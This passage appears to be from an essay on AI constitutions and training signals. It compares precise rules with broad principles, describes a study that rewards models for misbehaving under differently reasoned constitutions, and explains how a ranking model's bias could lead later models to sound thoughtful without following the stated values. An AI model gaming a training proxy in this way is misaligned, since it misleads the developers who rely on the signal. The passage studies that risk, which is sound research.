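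Others think that broad principles leave too much open. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* argues that an instruction to be helpful and honest is no use for classifying conversations. Its document on harassment runs to over 300 lines so that annotators decide cases by the text rather than by their prior beliefs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) likewise predicts, but does not show, that different judges may reach different verdicts on a vague rule and similar ones on a precise rule.

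A precise rule can replace the value in the text itself, where a careful reader could notice the replacement. A broad principle is less likely to misstate the value, but it leaves the application to judgement, which is where application capture happens. How precise the text should be probably depends on its purpose. A classifier that must treat thousands of similar messages alike needs more detail than a tutor responding to one confused student.

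Experiments can test whether giving a model reasons for its rules makes the trained behaviour more durable, as the argument for principles assumes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains models on three constitutions that share five rules, then rewards the models for misbehaving. One constitution gives no reasons, another says that the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigns them, and the third derives four of the rules from the fifth.

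### Why training still needs a signal

None of these proposals removes the need for a proxy, because training changes a model only through examples or scores, and someone or something has to select them. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Each ranking is a judgment of which response fits the principles better. If the ranking model gives slightly higher ranks to responses that sound thoughtful, later models can learn to sound thoughtful regardless of what is in the constitution.

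The other proposals leave the same gap. An authoritative statement can override a bad measure, and a log can record when the measure was introduced, but the company still needs another signal to train the tutor. If stakeholders choose the measure, it could still replace the value. After Moral Graph Elicitation has identified a value, people or AI annotators could use it to select responses, but Edelman and colleagues note that this step isn't part of the method.

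The tutoring company will therefore have to train on an imperfect measure. It could have a judge score how well students explain their reasoning, which is closer to understanding than the quiz, and keep the six-week test and the teachers' interviews out of training. If the judge's scores kept rising while the interview results stopped improving, the company would have reason to stop the run and check what the judge had begun to reward.
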